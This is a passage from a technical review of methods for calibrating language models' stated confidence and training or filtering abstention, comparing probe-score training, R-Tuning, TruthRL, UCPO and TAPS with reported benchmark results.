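Training can remove the need to read activations after the model is released. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a probe's scores to teach models what confidence to state. They were motivated partly by Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks commitment more than correctness. If so, rescaling stated confidence won't be enough to make it measure correctness.

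They worked with two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. The probe read the hidden state between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer, and the researchers trained it on 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They then built the training data in four steps:

1. The model wrote 20 responses to each question, with a stated confidence in each.
2. The probe scored every response.
3. A program replaced the stated confidence with the probe's score, both in the reasoning and at the end.
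4. Another model discarded responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number, for instance "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35.

One question was which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture. The right answer is Glasgow, but Qwen answered York with a confidence of 85. The probe scored this answer 0.665, so the program changed the 85 to 66 and left the rest of the response unchanged. The researchers then trained the base version of each model on 10,000 such responses. In a variant, every response to a question got the average probe score for that question.

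The table gives results for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA and its average results across three other sets of factual questions. ConfTuner is an earlier method that trains the final stated number directly on whether the answer was right.

| Source of the stated confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
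| Original model, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Trained on the share of right answers per question | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Trained on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on the average probe score per question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Unlike rescaling, training on probe scores improved the ranking as well as the calibration. By the bell-curve method, if three quarters of a model's answers are right, raising AUROC from 0.825 to 0.928 would increase selective accuracy at 80 per cent coverage from about 85 to about 89 per cent. A perfect signal would reach 94 per cent. On the other question sets, ConfTuner ranked answers better than either version trained on probe scores. An operator who withholds a fixed share of answers might therefore prefer it, although the result comes from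 a single training run. But ConfTuner's final number often contradicts the reasoning. When the reasoning also included a confidence, the two differed by more than 20 points in 28 per cent of responses, compared with 0.1 per cent for the model trained on probe scores.

The share of sampled answers that were right estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions better than the probe did, but using those shares as training labels gave worse results. To find out why, Xi and colleagues combined the ranking from one set of labels with the values from the other. ECE on the new sets of questions was 0.145 with the probe's ranking and the sampled labels' values, and 0.233 with the reverse combination. They suggest that a model can learn the probe's ranking because the information is already in its hidden states, whereas it can only memorise other differences in accuracy one question at a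 time.

The probe was much better at recognising which questions Qwen could answer than at picking the right answer from several attempts at one question, where its AUROC was only 0.65. This is probably why averaging its score over all responses to a question did no harm and reduced ECE further on new questions.

The trained model also missed errors that the probe missed. Xi and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question with the options in four different orders. When Qwen chose the same wrong answer all four times, every method's average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.89, and the probe's was 0.67. These errors resemble the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied, and a model trained to repeat a probe's score has no new evidence for detecting them.

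The scores were also less reliable on very different questions. On SimpleQA, where Qwen got only about 7 per cent right, training cut ECE about fivefold, but the remaining error was still clear. On mathematics, the original probe still ranked answers usefully, but its scores no longer matched how often the answers were correct. Within those limits, the method, unlike trained refusals, gives text-only users a number on which they can set their own threshold.

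### Training a model to decline

A model trained to decline needs no threshold at all. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of training one.

R-Tuning trains a model on supervised examples. It first records which training questions the model gets right, then trains the model to give the correct answer followed by "I am sure" if it had been right, or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. During testing, R-Tuning counts "unsure" as an abstention.

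TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training favours those with higher rewards. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1, and an abstention a fixed amount a, usually 0. By the same reasoning as the cost rule described earlier, the model should answer if its probability p of being right meets this condition:

p > (1 + a) / 2

With a = 0, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50 per cent. This threshold rises to 75 per cent with a = 0.5 and falls to 25 per cent with a = −0.5.

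The trained models didn't follow this rule. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 73.9 per cent of the questions when trained with a = −0.5 and 72.7 per cent with either 0 or 0.5. Coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the ninth, Llama answered more questions when abstaining earned more, the opposite of what the reward should produce. When Zhang and colleagues changed a from −1 to −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, although the model should then have declined only questions on which it had less than a 5 per cent chance of being right. Even retraining therefore can't reliably produce a particular coverage.

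UCPO also rewards right answers, wrong answers and abstentions differently, but during training it recalculates the value of abstaining based on how well the model's other responses did. This is meant to keep models from settling into a narrow range of coverage.

### Better answers or better abstention

Training can improve a model's answers as well as its abstention. Zhang and colleagues separate the two effects by counting what happens to each answer.

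Suppose the original model answers N questions and gets a share r₀ of them wrong. After training, the model answers a share c. Some answers that used to be wrong are now right (fixed), and some that used to be right are now wrong (broken). Among the questions it declines, some would originally have had wrong answers. The number of remaining errors is

errors = r₀N − (fixed − broken) − wrong answers withheld

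Right answers withheld don't appear, because they were never errors. Dividing by cN, the number of answers given, turns this into selective risk:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

Here G_ans is (fixed − broken)/(cN) and measures *answering ability*. G_dis is the rejection precision, based on the original model's answers, and measures *distinguishing ability*. When two methods start from the same model and have the same coverage, only G_ans and G_dis can differ.

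Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and coverage is set at 80 per cent. A filter withholds 20 answers, 15 of them wrong, which leaves 25 errors among 80 answers, a risk of 31 per cent. A trained model declines 20 questions, 14 of which the original model got wrong. That would leave 26 errors, but the trained model also corrects 6 of them and introduces 2 new ones, so it makes 22 errors, a risk of 27.5 per cent. The trained model has the lower risk even though it is worse at choosing what to withhold.

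The real results were similar. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with TruthRL had a risk of 16.2 per cent, compared with 22.1 per cent for the original model with a semantic-entropy filter at the same coverage. Better answers lowered the risk by 6.1 points, while slightly worse abstention raised it by 0.2.

On average across three models and three benchmarks, the original model wrongly answered 84.3 per cent of the questions that TruthRL declined. For filters on the original model, the figure was 59.5 per cent using mean log-probability, 74.8 per cent using P(True) and 84.6 per cent using semantic entropy. TruthRL therefore looks much better at abstaining than a filter using a weak score such as mean log-probability, but no better than one using a strong score such as semantic entropy.

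### Accuracy training followed by a filter

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, ordinary training for accuracy, with a separate filter to handle abstention, might provide the same advantage. Zhang and colleagues call this method TAPS (Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select). Reinforcement learning first rewards right answers with 1 and everything else with −1. The filter then scores each answer and withholds those below a threshold. Their best scoring method was a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state at the end of the response, fitted after the accuracy training.

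The table gives the average selective risk over the nine combinations. Each row compares methods at the coverage of the model trained to decline. "Entropy" means semantic entropy, and the number after TruthRL is the reward for abstaining.

| Trained to decline | Its own risk | Original model, entropy | Original model, probe | TAPS, entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
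| TruthRL (0.5) | 28.1% | 31.4% | 31.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL (0) | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| TruthRL (−0.5) | 27.3% | 31.0% | 31.2% | 27.0% | 25.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

TAPS with a probe had an average risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning and 9.4 points lower than UCPO. TruthRL is the only serious competitor of the three, because R-Tuning and UCPO did worse on average than simply filtering the original model. Beating those two therefore gives little evidence about accuracy training.

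Accuracy training raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points. It lowered risk at matched coverage in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.5 points on average. The average reduction was about 4.7 points with the probe and 2.3 with semantic entropy.

The difference arose because accuracy training often made the model's outputs less useful for predicting its errors. This was clearest for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the AUROC of log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often fell considerably on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The probe's AUROC fell less because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to the trained model's hidden states. At R-Tuning's coverage on TriviaQA, accuracy training raised Llama's risk from 7.1 to 9.7 per cent when abstention was based on semantic entropy, but lowered it from 8.2 to 6.0 per cent when abstention was based on the probe.

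Before accuracy training, the probe did not beat semantic entropy on any of the table's averages. After training, it did better in every row, without requiring the model to generate additional answers. The case for reading the activations may therefore depend on the model's training, and a comparison made before a new round of training may not hold after it.

TAPS with a probe had a higher risk than TruthRL in 10 of 27 comparisons. On the two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, TAPS had a slightly higher average risk than TruthRL, by 0.3 points with the probe and 0.9 with semantic entropy. Its overall lead over TruthRL comes entirely from the third model, Qwen3-8B, where its risk was 5.1 points lower. TruthRL sometimes did badly on that model. For example, on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, its risk was 31.5 per cent, compared with 28.5 per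 cent for the original model with a semantic-entropy filter.

Grading errors probably don't explain the results. A language model graded the test answers, and it agreed with human labels on 91 per cent of 300 responses. Of its 27 disagreements, 25 were right answers that it failed to mark as right, and the rate was similar before and after training. A more important limit is that Zhang and colleagues trained and tested separately on each benchmark, which is the easiest setting for a probe. Stacey and colleagues found that probes lost much of their ability to rank answers when the dataset changed, and TAPS with a probe could lose its advantage in the same way.

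### The case for training abstention into the model

Supporters of trained abstention can accept all of this and still prefer training for practical reasons. A filter needs software around the model, and steering requires monitoring and changing activations while the model runs. Yang, Qiu and colleagues make this argument in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* for a method that trains the effect of steering into the weights. The aim is a model that answers the questions it knows and declines the others without a filter or steering. People can also use such a model through a text-only interface, even if they have no graded questions and don't know how to choose a threshold.

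They can also argue that training created the problem and should correct it. As Xi and colleagues point out, rewarding only correct answers gives a lucky guess the same reward as an answer based on knowledge, and gives an abstention no more than an error. TAPS uses this kind of reward in its first stage. This stage therefore encourages the model to guess, and anyone who runs the model without the filter will see all the guesses.

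Results from Llama 3.2 3B suggest that trained abstention can work well. When asked about events after its training data, it refused 97.5 per cent of the questions it failed to answer correctly, whereas Qwen3-1.7B refused only about a third. Kazei notes that Meta's training for Llama 3 included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar.

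Llama's hidden states also contained more information about correctness. On PopQA, a probe beat the best predictor based on the question alone by 24.9 percentage points of accuracy for Llama and by 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. The gain was only 5.8 points for the larger Qwen3-4B, so size doesn't explain the difference. When Kazei applied Llama's probe to another set of questions without refitting it, the probe also kept about 81 per cent of its advantage over always guessing the more common label. If the refusal training caused the stronger signal, training a model to abstain could improve the signal that a filter reads. But the models differ in many other ways, and nearly every question about recent events named a year, so Llama could have learned to refuse partly from that cue.

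An operator can also combine the two approaches. Zhang and colleagues fitted a probe to the answers that TruthRL still gave on Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, the combination did about as well as TAPS. On Natural Questions and PopQA, it was sometimes better than TAPS at low coverage but worse near TruthRL's own coverage. Because the model has written no answer to the questions it declined, the probe can only lower coverage further, and an operator who wants more of those questions answered would need a different model.
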